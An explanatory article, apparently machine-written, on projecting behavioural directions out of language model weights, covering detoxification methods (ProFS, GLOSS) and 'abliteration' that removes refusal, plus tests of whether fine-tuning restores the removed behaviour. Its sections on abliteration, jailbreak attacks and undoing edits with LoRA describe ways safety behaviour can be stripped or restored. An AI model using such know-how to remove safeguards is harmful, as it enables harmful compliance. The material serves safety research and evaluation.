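# Adversarial robustness of language models after a direction is projected out of their weights

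## What projecting a direction out of the weights does

Weight projection edits a trained language model so that chosen weight matrices can't produce any output along one direction in the model's internal activations. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Its weights are the numbers learned in training, and its activations are the numbers it computes for each piece of text. Researchers have found directions in those activations that track a behavior, such as toxic language or the refusal of harmful requests. Projecting such a direction out of the weights weakens the behavior, and requires only some example text and matrix arithmetic, with no further training.

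It is harder to tell whether the behavior will stay away. Someone could try to bring it back by fine-tuning the edited model (training it a little more on new data), adding the missing activations back while the model runs, or finding prompts that elicit the behavior in another way. The same doubts apply to two approaches that require more compute: unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a model, and tamper-resistant training, which tries to make a model's safeguards survive later changes to its weights.

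### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one running vector for each token. That vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to each other through it. The stream starts as the token's embedding, the vector that the model stores for that token. Each layer then makes two additions. Its attention part moves information between token positions, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at a single position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as

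new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. (The formula leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the vector along the way.) Information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively cancels it.

The reading matrices, which take the stream as input, are the attention query, key and value matrices and the first matrix of the MLP. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) also includes the unembedding, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token. The writing matrices, which produce what goes into the stream, are the token embedding, the attention output matrix, the last matrix of the MLP and, in models that have one, the positional embedding.

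No single coordinate of the stream has a special role. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a concept to line up with one coordinate, so researchers look for directions instead. If d is a vector of length 1 and h is the stream, the dot product d^T h is the coefficient of h along d. The linear representation hypothesis holds that for many concepts there is a d whose coefficient tracks how strongly the concept is present, and that adding or subtracting d changes the model's behavior accordingly. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Known exceptions include the days of the week, which some models represent in a circle. Barez and colleagues also caution that a direction that steers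 a model toward or away from refusing need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

### Estimating a direction

Researchers usually estimate the direction as a difference of means. They collect two sets of text, one that shows or provokes the behavior and one that does not, and record the residual stream at the same layer and token position for every text. They then average the recorded activations within each set and subtract one mean from the other to get a vector v. Dividing v by its length gives the direction d.

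Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, with a mean of (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d = (0.6, 0.8).

A difference of means is only a correlation, and the two sets of text will differ in more than the behavior of interest. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) therefore computed candidate vectors at different layers and positions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then tested the effect of each. Removing a good candidate had to reduce refusal of harmful requests while leaving answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and adding it had to cause refusal of harmless requests. These tests establish that the direction has a causal role in refusal but not what it means, and the team acknowledged that their "refusal direction" might stand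 for something like harm or danger.

### The edit

Let W be a writing matrix and z its input, so that the matrix adds Wz to the stream. Weight projection replaces W with

W' = W - d d^T W

The proof that this does what it should takes one line, which Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, give in nearly this form:

W'z = (W - d d^T W)z = Wz - d(d^T Wz)

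The right-hand side is the old output minus its component along d. Directional ablation of that output makes the same subtraction on the activations while the model runs. Since d has length 1, the new output's coefficient along d is d^T Wz - d^T Wz = 0. This holds for every z, so no input can make the edited matrix write along d.

If W is the 2-by-2 identity matrix and d = (0.6, 0.8), as above, the input (1, 1) gives the output (1, 1) before the edit. The output's coefficient along d is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the edit subtracts 1.4d = (0.84, 1.12). This leaves (0.16, -0.12), whose coefficient along d is 0.096 - 0.096 = 0. An input at right angles to d, such as (4, -3), comes through unchanged. The edit removes half the dimensions in this example, but a much smaller share in a real model. The 14-billion-parameter model that Nadaf (2026) studied in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing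 Persona Subspace* has a stream of 5,120 dimensions, so removing one direction leaves 5,119.

Arditi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the whole model. If every writing matrix, including the embeddings, and every bias (a constant that a layer adds to its output) gets the edit, the stream starts with no component along d and nothing adds one later. The edited model then behaves just as the original would under directional ablation at every layer. If some writing matrices are left out, the guarantee covers only the matrices that got the edit. Methods for reducing toxicity usually leave some out. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) and *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) project a small set of directions out of the MLP matrices only, so attention heads can still write along them. This gap can matter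 in practice. After one of the weight edits that Nadaf tried against a harmful persona, about 97% of the signal that carried the persona formed again inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear. All of these methods also leave the reading matrices unchanged, so a component along d that arrives by another route can still affect them.

The edit can also be weakened or reversed. Multiplying the subtracted term by a number a between 0 and 1 reduces the behavior without removing it. With a = 0.5, the example's output is (0.58, 0.44) and its coefficient is 0.7, half of what it was. Adding the term instead of subtracting it amplifies the existing component. Adding a fixed vector to the stream is a different operation. As Glass and colleagues note, it cannot be built into a weight matrix, because the matrix's output depends on its input and the fixed vector does not.

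Projecting out a direction sets its coefficient to zero, which may not be a normal value. In the two-dimensional example, the harmful mean has coefficient 6.4 and the harmless mean has 1.4, and projection sets both to 0, which is typical of neither. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this objection to directional ablation. The operation removes all the information about the concept that a linear readout could recover, but it may leave a vector that the model can't process properly. The paper reports that Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent model rather than a transformer, produced nonsense under ablation. The 13 transformers that Arditi and colleagues tested mostly kept their abilities, so this failure is possible but not usual.

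Papers differ on which side of W they put the projection, and sometimes this changes the edit. The formula above multiplies on the left because it treats activations as columns. If activations are rows, the same edit is W - W d d^T. Duan and colleagues mix the two conventions, writing MLP outputs as rows but putting the projection on the left, so their formula works only if the matrix is transposed first. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) uses columns but multiplies on the right, which removes the direction from the matrix's *input* instead of its output. The two edits give the same result when W is the identity matrix, but they differ if W doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second. For the input (1, 1), the left-hand edit then gives (0.8, -0.6), with coefficient 0 along d. The right-hand edit gives (0.32, -0.12), with coefficient 0.096, so some of the direction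 remains in the output. The term weight projection refers to the left-hand edit.

### Removing harm and removing refusal

People use this algebra for opposite purposes. Uppaal, Duan and their colleagues remove toxicity to make a model safer. Arditi and colleagues removed refusal, which makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests. Edits with that aim are now called abliteration. "Robust" therefore has opposite meanings in the two cases, because a safeguard fails if toxicity returns to a detoxified model but is restored if refusal returns to an abliterated one.

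Evidence about how easily refusal returns applies only partly to toxicity, and one reason is the data that people fine-tune on. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the examples in OpenOrca, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, are explicit refusals, so ordinary fine-tuning can push a model back toward refusing. Nobody compiles such datasets to teach abuse, so fine-tuning presumably does less to make a detoxified model toxic again unless someone intends it to. Glass and colleagues also suggest that refusal may return easily because the model can reuse circuits it already has for refusing. That argument does apply to toxicity, which the model learned from its training text before anyone edited it.

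Refusal is also closer to a decision, which an ordinary chat model has to make before the first word of its answer, whereas toxicity is a property of wording and can enter at any point in a reply. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal, and that jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusal) can suppress refusal without changing the representation of harmfulness. If so, an abliterated model may still represent a request as harmful, and later training could reconnect that representation to refusal. Toxicity has no obvious equivalent to this separate representation.

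Even refusal results differ between older chat models and reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* and found that the choice to refuse can form during the chain of thought. Ablating a refusal direction made all four more compliant, but less reliably than in earlier chat models, and it typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30% in relative terms.

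Findings about how the weights change transfer best from one removed behavior to another. If fine-tuning barely changes an edited matrix and works through other weights, that is informative whichever behavior the edit removed. By contrast, how often refusal returned is weak evidence about how often toxicity would return.

### What an attacker can change

An intervention can change a model's weights, activations or prompt. Changing the weights means fine-tuning the model or editing its matrices directly. Changing the activations means adding a vector to the residual stream (activation injection) or removing a component from it (directional ablation) while the model runs, which leaves the stored weights unchanged. A prompt attack changes only the input text.

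| Access | Weights | Activations | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights: anyone can download the model | Any edit or fine-tuning run | Yes | Yes, including the system prompt |
| Fine-tuning service: the provider trains a private copy on the customer's data | Only through the training data | No | Yes |
| Chat interface | No | No | Yes, usually beneath the provider's system prompt |

The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text, can greatly affect how often a model complies with harmful requests after refusal is projected out of its weights. Arditi and colleagues tested a version of Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023, modified in this way. It complied with 22.6% of harmful requests under its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and with 79.9% without that prompt. Someone who has the weights can always leave the prompt out. The prompt made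 little difference for Qwen 7B, another model of that generation, which complied with 79.2% of the requests with it and 74.8% without it.

Truong designed a defense against abliteration and states that it is useless once the unprotected weights are public, because an attacker can start from those. Projecting out a harmful behavior likewise gives no protection if the original model is already available for download.

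Most people who change a model's weights are adapting it to their own tasks, not attacking it. They include users of open-weight models and customers of fine-tuning services. An edit has to survive their changes as well as deliberate attacks.

### The measures

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under attack, so it depends on what counts as an answer. A simple method searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", but Arditi and colleagues show that it can mistake harmless replies for harmful ones and harmful replies for refusals. Asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one edited model politely corrected the premise, which was neither a refusal nor harmful. Another opened with a disclaimer and then supplied the harmful material. For their attack success rates, they instead used a classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.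 Yamaguchi and colleagues used StrongREJECT, which scores a reply from 0 to 1, based partly on how specific and convincing it is. Rates from different scoring methods are not directly comparable. Work on toxicity mostly reports a different measure, the average score that a toxicity classifier gives to the model's continuations of test prompts.

The main measure for unlearning is accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, so unlearning methods are meant to lower a model's score to about that level. A relearning attack is meant to raise the score again by fine-tuning the unlearned model on a little data. WMDP measures knowledge, whereas attack success rate measures willingness to answer dangerous requests. A model may therefore do well on WMDP even if it refuses every dangerous request, or badly even if it refuses none.

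Neither number means much without a check on general ability, because a model can look safe or "restored" and still be too damaged to be useful. The standard check is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Arditi and colleagues found that Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% before they removed refusal and 79.8% afterwards, so the edited model was compliant and as knowledgeable as before. Truong applied an existing defense called CAST to Llama-3-8B, and attack success on HarmBench fell to zero. However, MMLU also fell from 69.1% to 33.3%, and a second safety classifier labeled 83% of the outputs unsafe.

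MMLU scores can also understate damage. Truong's own defense lowered Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score only from 74.1% to 69.3%, but its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. A model that still picks the right answer from a list may have lost much of its ability to work one out, which is the ability that matters for many kinds of misuse.

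## What the projection leaves in the network

Uppaal and colleagues introduced ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) in 2024, and Duan and colleagues later introduced GLOSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression). Both methods use weight projection to lower a model's toxicity scores considerably, but a good deal of toxicity remains.

The two teams measure toxicity in nearly the same way. They give the model 1,199 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of text that tends to make language models produce abusive output. The Detoxify classifier then scores each continuation from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

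### ProFS

ProFS starts from 500 pairs of sentences, each a harmless text and a toxic variant of it. Uppaal and colleagues assume that a sentence's activation is roughly a sum of parts: one common to all text, one for the subject matter, one for toxicity (in the toxic sentence only) and some noise. The two sentences in a pair share their subject matter, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels that part. From a middle layer upward, the method treats each layer separately:

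1. It subtracts each harmless sentence's activation from that of its toxic partner and stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix T.
2. It averages the harmless activations to get a vector m, and removes each row's component along m.
3. It applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to T. This yields directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the rows' total squared length each one accounts for. ProFS keeps the first k of them, v1 to vk.
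4. It projects those k directions out of the MLP's last matrix, replacing W with W - (v1 v1^T + ... + vk vk^T) W.

On GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, the projection lowered toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8%. Direct preference optimization, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of texts to favor one over the other, lowered it only to 36.4%, with four times as many pairs.

The second step keeps the edit from removing the mean m, which corresponds to commas, "the" and other frequent tokens. Without this step, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but the model wrote nonsense. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 94.9, compared with 32.5 for the full method.

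The choice of k carries a similar risk. Researchers interpret a direction by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and looking at the highest-scoring tokens. In layer 14 of GPT-2, these tokens were curse words for the first two directions and political and editorial vocabulary for the third and fourth. Uppaal and colleagues set k to 2 for this model, so the edit spares those topics. The choice of layers matters even more. Editing layers 15 to 24 gave the 26.8% result, but editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.6%.

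The paper's title calls the method "robust", meaning robust to mislabeled training data, not to attacks. If someone swaps the labels of a pair, its row t in T becomes -t. The directions that SVD finds depend only on the sum of the products t t^T, and (-t)(-t)^T = t t^T, so the swap doesn't change them. With half of the labels swapped, ProFS still reduced toxicity to 28.2%, while DPO raised it to 51.4%.

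### GLOSS

Duan and colleagues argue that many layers are poorly suited to finding toxic directions. In Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model from 2025, the leading directions from some of the middle layers matched curse words, but the leading direction in layer 27 matched words such as "Conference" and "Broadcasting". Projecting out the layer 27 direction would damage the model without making it less toxic.

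They also found that some layers share nearly the same toxic direction. When they added the direction from layer 20 to average activations at layers 0 and 27, the top-scoring tokens at both layers changed to curse words. This is consistent with the view that the residual stream is a shared channel, in which a direction can keep its meaning from layer to layer.

GLOSS therefore collects candidate directions from every layer, using the same kind of SVD on MLP outputs, and ranks them together. A candidate's score is the share of its top tokens that appear on a list of bad words. The method keeps candidates that score well above average, then uses principal component analysis to reduce them to a small set of directions. It projects this set out of the MLPs across a range of layers. For Qwen3-8B-base, the set has 8 directions in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

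Duan and colleagues compared the methods on several models. These are the average scores on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Model | Unedited | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | 0.452 | 0.317 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3-14B-base | 0.469 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.296 | 0.245 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.231 | 0.228 |

On Qwen3-8B-base, 56% of the original score remained after GLOSS and 70% after ProFS. On Gemma-2-9B, the two methods performed almost equally. Results also depend on the prompts. On a second set, PolygloToxicityPrompts, GLOSS lowered Qwen3-8B-base's score from 0.614 to 0.134, about 22% of the original.

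More data would probably not remove the remaining toxicity. Using 2,000 pairs instead of 500 lowered the toxicity score for Qwen3-8B-base only from 0.253 to 0.250. Removing a larger subspace lowered toxicity further but raised perplexity. The choice of directions clearly matters, since projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the score at 0.462. The remaining toxicity seems to be a kind that these sentence pairs don't reveal, or that shares directions with ordinary language.

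The score may also overstate how much the projection removed. Duan and colleagues scored only the first 10 tokens of each continuation, and GLOSS selects directions by their link to listed bad words. In one of their examples, the prompt is a complaint that breaks off after "politically correct". The unedited Qwen3-8B-base continued with "crap" and more complaints, and its continuation scored 0.955. The edited model continued with "language" instead of the swear word, but it still complained, in this case about people who are afraid of giving offense. That continuation scored 0.091.

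### Rebuilding toxicity from other vectors

An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each of its neurons:

MLP output = m1 v1 + m2 v2 + ... + mn vn

Here each v is a neuron's value vector, a column of the MLP's last matrix. The weight m is how strongly the neuron fires, which depends on how well the residual stream matches the neuron's key vector in the first matrix. Some neurons have value vectors that point toward toxic words. An obvious way to detoxify a model would be to find those neurons and switch them off.

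Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO training lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic neurons' value vectors. Small changes spread over many weights had shifted the residual stream so that these neurons fired less. When the researchers enlarged the key vectors of just 7 toxic neurons, the neurons fired strongly again and toxicity rose to 0.458, with no retraining and no loss of fluency.

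Later work contradicts the implication that a few neurons produce most of the toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set only the toxic neurons in four original models to the levels they have after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from slight shifts in neurons throughout the MLPs. Just over half of all neurons moved away from toxicity, and the others moved toward it. Part of the reduction came from neurons that point away from toxicity and fired more after training.

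The two results are compatible. Amplifying seven neurons can add a large amount of toxicity to the residual stream, even if the model normally produces most of its toxicity by other means.

Duan and colleagues tested deletion on GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B-Base by setting the output of the 500 most toxic value vectors to zero. Toxicity fell by only 0.08 on GPT-2 and 0.04 on Qwen3. They argue that the remaining vectors can combine to produce the same output. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 value vectors (4,096 in each of 24 layers), but its residual stream has only 1,024 dimensions. Deleting 500 vectors leaves about 95 for every dimension, so the remaining vectors can combine in many ways to produce any given direction.

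A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let the first coordinate stand for toxicity, and take the value vectors

a = (1, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8), c = (-0.6, 0.8)

Only a is purely toxic, and c points away from toxicity. If someone deletes a, the model can still compute b - c = (1.2, 0), which is also purely toxic. Subtracting c is realistic because neurons in Qwen3 can have negative weights. Duan and colleagues found that reversing the sign of several value vectors with no link to toxic words makes them match curse words.

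Projecting out (1, 0) prevents this by turning both b and c into (0, 0.8), and no combination of these vectors has a toxic component. This is the main argument for removing a subspace instead of a list of neurons.

However, the deletion experiment doesn't prove that recombination accounts for all of the remaining toxicity, because the attention heads remained active throughout and also write to the residual stream.

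### What the edit does not reach

ProFS and GLOSS leave the reading matrices unchanged, and the residual stream can still carry toxic content for them to read. A curse word in the prompt adds its embedding to the stream, and attention heads can copy its content to later positions. The MLPs outside the edited range also keep their original weights. Duan and colleagues edited layers 6 to 28 of Qwen3-8B-base, so layers near the start and the end could still write along the toxic directions.

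The attack that Lee and colleagues used on a DPO-trained model should work less well on a model edited by projection. The attack enlarges a neuron's key vector so that the neuron writes more of its value vector, but projection has removed the toxic component from that value vector. The attack could still amplify any toxic content the value vector carries in directions that the edit missed.

Attention may matter as much as the MLPs. Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with Toxification Reversal, a 2023 method that changes only the activations of attention heads. Toxification Reversal lowered GPT-2's toxicity to 27.9%, almost the same as the 26.8% ProFS reached by editing the MLPs. Toxicity evidently depends on both parts of the network, either because each produces some of its own or because attention passes it to the MLPs. ProFS and GLOSS edit only the MLPs.

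Toxicity also takes up more than one direction. Yang and colleagues applied SVD to the 128 most toxic value vectors in GPT-2 Medium and found that each of the first three directions matched different toxic words. A single value vector could point toward toxicity along one of these directions and away from it along another. For this reason, GLOSS removes between 5 and 14 directions, depending on the model. But a token's final score is the dot product of the residual stream with that token's output vector, so removing 8 of 4,096 dimensions deletes only the part of a curse word's vector that lies in those 8. The model can still raise the word's score through the other 4,088.

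Finally, the model retains information about what toxic language means. Uppaal and colleagues edited Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, using pairs of better and worse assistant replies. The edited model could still interpret and follow harmless requests that contained toxic vocabulary. They count this as a success, since a useful model must be able to discuss abuse. But it also means that the edit left in place much of what the model would need to produce abusive text again.

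### Self-repair

When researchers disable one part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss. This effect, called self-repair, makes the disabled part look less important than it was. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured it for individual attention heads across several model families in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token. If replacing the head's output with unrelated activations lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3.

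They found that repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss. They identified two causes:

- **Layer normalization:** before the final step, the model divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so everything left in it gets scaled up. By a rough estimate, this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.
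- **Anti-erasure:** some later neurons partly cancel what earlier parts write. If a head adds x and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, their net effect is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the model loses only 0.3x.

Neither mechanism requires the network to detect damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, take this further and argue that the compensation is a fixed relationship that is already active before anyone removes anything. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The team varied the signal in those neurons on a scale called λ. At λ = 1 the signal has its normal value, at λ = -1 it has the value it would take for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is the midpoint. Within that range, the contribution of a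 later component to the verdict followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Each component has a fixed slope γ. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, which works against the main signal. For example, let own = 0.2 and γ = -0.5. In the intact model (λ = 1), the component contributes -0.3, so it opposes the verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes 0.2 and appears to compensate, although its rule hasn't changed. Of the 81 components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The alignment between a component's input weights and the main neuron's output roughly predicted how steep its slope was. Ahmad and colleagues disagree with Rushing and Nanda about normalization, which explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

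If the same holds for toxicity, self-repair begins as soon as someone edits the weights, so the toxicity scores for ProFS and GLOSS would already include its effect. Self-repair could help explain why so much toxicity remains, but it wouldn't make toxicity gradually return.

The λ scale also measures how abnormal a coefficient of zero can be. In the earlier two-dimensional refusal example, the midpoint between the harmful and harmless means (6.4 and 1.4) is 3.9, and each unit of λ is a step of 2.5. For a harmful request, a coefficient of zero corresponds to λ = (0 - 3.9)/2.5 = -1.56. This is well past the typical harmless value of λ = -1 and outside the range where the straight line holds.

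Both of these studies intervened on only one or two components at a time, and neither looked at toxicity. Projection, by contrast, edits many layers at once, so the later MLPs can't compensate along the removed directions either. A result from Uppaal and colleagues suggests that such compensation was small to begin with. They edited GPT-2's layers one at a time and then all together, and the separate effects on token probabilities added up to nearly the joint effect. If later MLPs had been compensating for earlier edits along those directions, the joint effect should have been noticeably larger than the sum. The attention heads could have compensated in both cases, since neither the single-layer edits nor the joint edit changed them.

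### Attacks on ProFS and GLOSS

Besides mislabeled data, Uppaal and colleagues tested prompts that had a malicious purpose but no toxic words. The edited Mistral 7B detected the intent and tended to refuse, without specific training to do so. They report example replies rather than a success rate, and the prompts were not designed to defeat the edit.

Duan and colleagues ran two automated jailbreak methods, GCG and AutoDAN, against Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Both methods use a model's gradients to search for prompt text that draws out harmful output. GLOSS kept toxicity well below that of the unedited models under both attacks, and the largest model resisted them best. Duan and colleagues report these results only in a chart, and they don't say whether the attacks were adaptive, with the search run against the edited models, or reused prompts found on the originals.

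These were also base models, which have no safety training and so no trained refusals for a jailbreak to bypass. The edited models produced less toxic wording in response to optimized prompts, but the test doesn't establish whether the edit would stop a chat model from helping with a harmful request.

None of these experiments fine-tuned the edited models or injected activations at inference, so they don't show how much of either it would take to make a ProFS or GLOSS model toxic again.

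## Fine-tuning after the edit

After a direction is projected out of a model's weights, anyone who has the weights can still fine-tune all of them, including the edited matrices, and this training could in principle undo the edit. When researchers tested this, the removed behavior often came back even though the edit stayed almost entirely in place.

### Why training could undo the edit

Weight projection adds -d d^T W to a matrix W. The row vector r = d^T W gives how strongly each input coordinate contributes to the output along d. The edit equals -d r, a column times a row, so it has rank one.

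LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, freezes W and trains a low-rank addition to it. A rank-one addition is also a column times a row, so it can equal d r, and

W' + d r = (W - d r) + d r = W

Projecting one direction out of a weight matrix is an edit of rank 1 at most, so a rank-1 LoRA can exactly undo it. In Llama-3-8B, the last matrix of each MLP has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, or about 58.7 million, but the LoRA needs only 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 numbers. Projecting out k directions gives an edit of rank k at most. GLOSS removes between 5 and 14 directions, so a LoRA of rank 14 would always be enough to undo it.

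Finding the update that reverses the projection is harder than representing it. Someone who has the original weights can calculate the removed row r, but it can't be recovered from the edited matrix alone, because W and W + d c become identical after projection for any row c. Training would have to rebuild r from the data. Partial edits are easier to undo, since subtracting only a fraction a of the component leaves (1 - a) r in the matrix, and rescaling that remainder would restore the original.

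LoRA training tends to produce additions of this simple shape. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that a trained adapter added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along a single line. However, those adapters were trained on models that had no edit to undo.

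A direction can also be written back without training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes this for models that refuse less after fine-tuning on a specialist subject. The method takes the refusal direction from the original model and writes it into the fine-tuned model's weights.

Ordinary gradient descent can write along d again too. Suppose the edited matrix receives an input z during training, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient with respect to the matrix is g z^T, so a step of size s gives

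W'' = W' - s g z^T

The edit made d^T W' zero, which leaves

d^T W'' = -s (d^T g) z^T

This is zero only if z is zero or d^T g is zero. The second condition holds only if a small change in the output along d would leave the loss unchanged. Later layers can still read d, so the loss will usually depend on it, and a single fine-tuning step is then enough for the matrix to start writing along d again.

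However, the new row is a multiple of z^T and need not resemble the old row r. In the earlier example, W is the identity matrix and d = (0.6, 0.8), so r is also (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the training input is z = (4, -3), the gradient is g = (-1, 0) and the step size is 0.01. Then d^T g = -0.6, and the new row is 0.006 × (4, -3) = (0.024, -0.018), which is at right angles to r. The matrix now writes 0.15 along d when it receives (4, -3), an input for which the original matrix wrote nothing along d. The step has restored some writing along d but none of the old pattern. Real training adds up many such steps, and common optimizers also rescale them, so only an experiment can determine how close the total comes to r.

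### What Glass and colleagues tested

Glass and colleagues took five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and made two edits to each, one to remove refusal and one to shorten answers. They then fine-tuned the edited models in two ways.

To remove refusal from the three Llama models, they projected the refusal direction out in full. For Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, they subtracted only part of it and varied the share by layer, using a search that balanced fewer refusals against side effects on harmless prompts. To shorten answers, they amplified a brevity direction in all five models.

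The fine-tuning was meant to resemble what ordinary users do. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to reproduce the answers in 262,144 examples from OpenOrca. In the reinforcement learning runs, the models generated answers to prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, and a separate reward model scored them. Both methods updated all the weights, which Glass and colleagues consider the worst case for an edit's survival.

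The team deliberately chose data that slightly encouraged refusal, because data unrelated to refusal would hardly have tested the edit. Refusals make up about 0.1% of OpenOrca, so the supervised runs contained roughly 262 of them. Reinforcement learning used only the prompts from hh-rlhf, so it included no written refusals, but the reward model gave harmful answers low scores.

To measure refusal, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests and had another language model label the replies. A warning followed by real help counted as compliance, and a reply that only pretended to help counted as a refusal. To measure brevity, they averaged the length of the answers to 300 prompts that asked for a very brief reply.

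### How much of the behavior came back

Behavioral preservation is the share of the edit's effect that remains after fine-tuning. For refusal it is

preservation = (R_base - R_ft) / (R_base - R_edit)

where R_base is the refusal rate of the original model, R_edit the rate just after the edit, and R_ft the rate after fine-tuning. A value of 1 means that the whole effect survived, and 0 means that the model refuses as often as it did originally. Llama-3-8B refused 98% of the harmful requests before the edit, 4% after it and 45% after supervised fine-tuning, so its preservation was

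(0.98 - 0.45) / (0.98 - 0.04) = 0.53 / 0.94 = 0.56

The edit had lost 44% of its effect. This figure is uncertain because the test used only 100 requests, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.66.

| Model | Refusal, original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | Preservation, supervised | After reinforcement learning | Preservation, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
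| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 0.38 | 8% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 0.47 | 1% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 0.56 | 3% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 0.15 | 14% | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | -0.04 | 10% | 0.89 |

The edit that removed refusal kept, on average, 31% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and 98% after reinforcement learning.

The edit still had some effect on SOLAR after fine-tuning. The edited version refused 62% of the requests, close to the unedited model's original 60%, but the same training raised the unedited model's rate to 79%. Averaged over all five models, the unedited versions refused 94% of the requests after supervised fine-tuning and the edited ones 61%.

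Glass and colleagues take the high refusal rate in the unedited models as confirmation that training reversed the edit's effect and didn't simply make every model refuse. The comparison can't establish this, because the unedited models already refused most requests and would have scored high in either case. A better control would be a model that had never learned to refuse. If the same data taught it to refuse as often, the edited models might have learned refusal from scratch instead of recovering it. About 262 examples seems very few for that, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

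Brevity survived better on average. The edit cut the mean answer length from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. The mean length was 68.6 tokens after supervised fine-tuning, with a mean preservation of 0.73, and 59.4 after reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues argue that a behavior returns to the extent that training pushes toward it, since OpenOrca contains some refusals but few examples that directly counter brevity.

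The averages fit that explanation better than the individual models do. All three Llama models kept the full brevity effect under supervised fine-tuning, while SOLAR lost all of it, with its answers going from 72.1 tokens back to 128.2. Qwen3-14B had a preservation of only 0.29, though its answers were so short to begin with that this amounts to about 10 tokens. SOLAR and Qwen3-14B also recovered the most refusal. Some property of the models themselves probably matters as well as the partial projection, because every model got the same kind of edit for brevity and the same two still did worst.

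### Why reinforcement learning restored so little refusal

Glass and colleagues warn that the gap between 69% and 2% is not a fair comparison of the two training methods. The data differed, and the supervised runs also took more and larger training steps.

Reinforcement learning could still plausibly disturb an edit less than supervised fine-tuning does, because it can only reward answers that the model produces. Just after the edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 1 in 100 harmful requests, so there were almost no refusals to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, supplies complete refusals for the model to copy.

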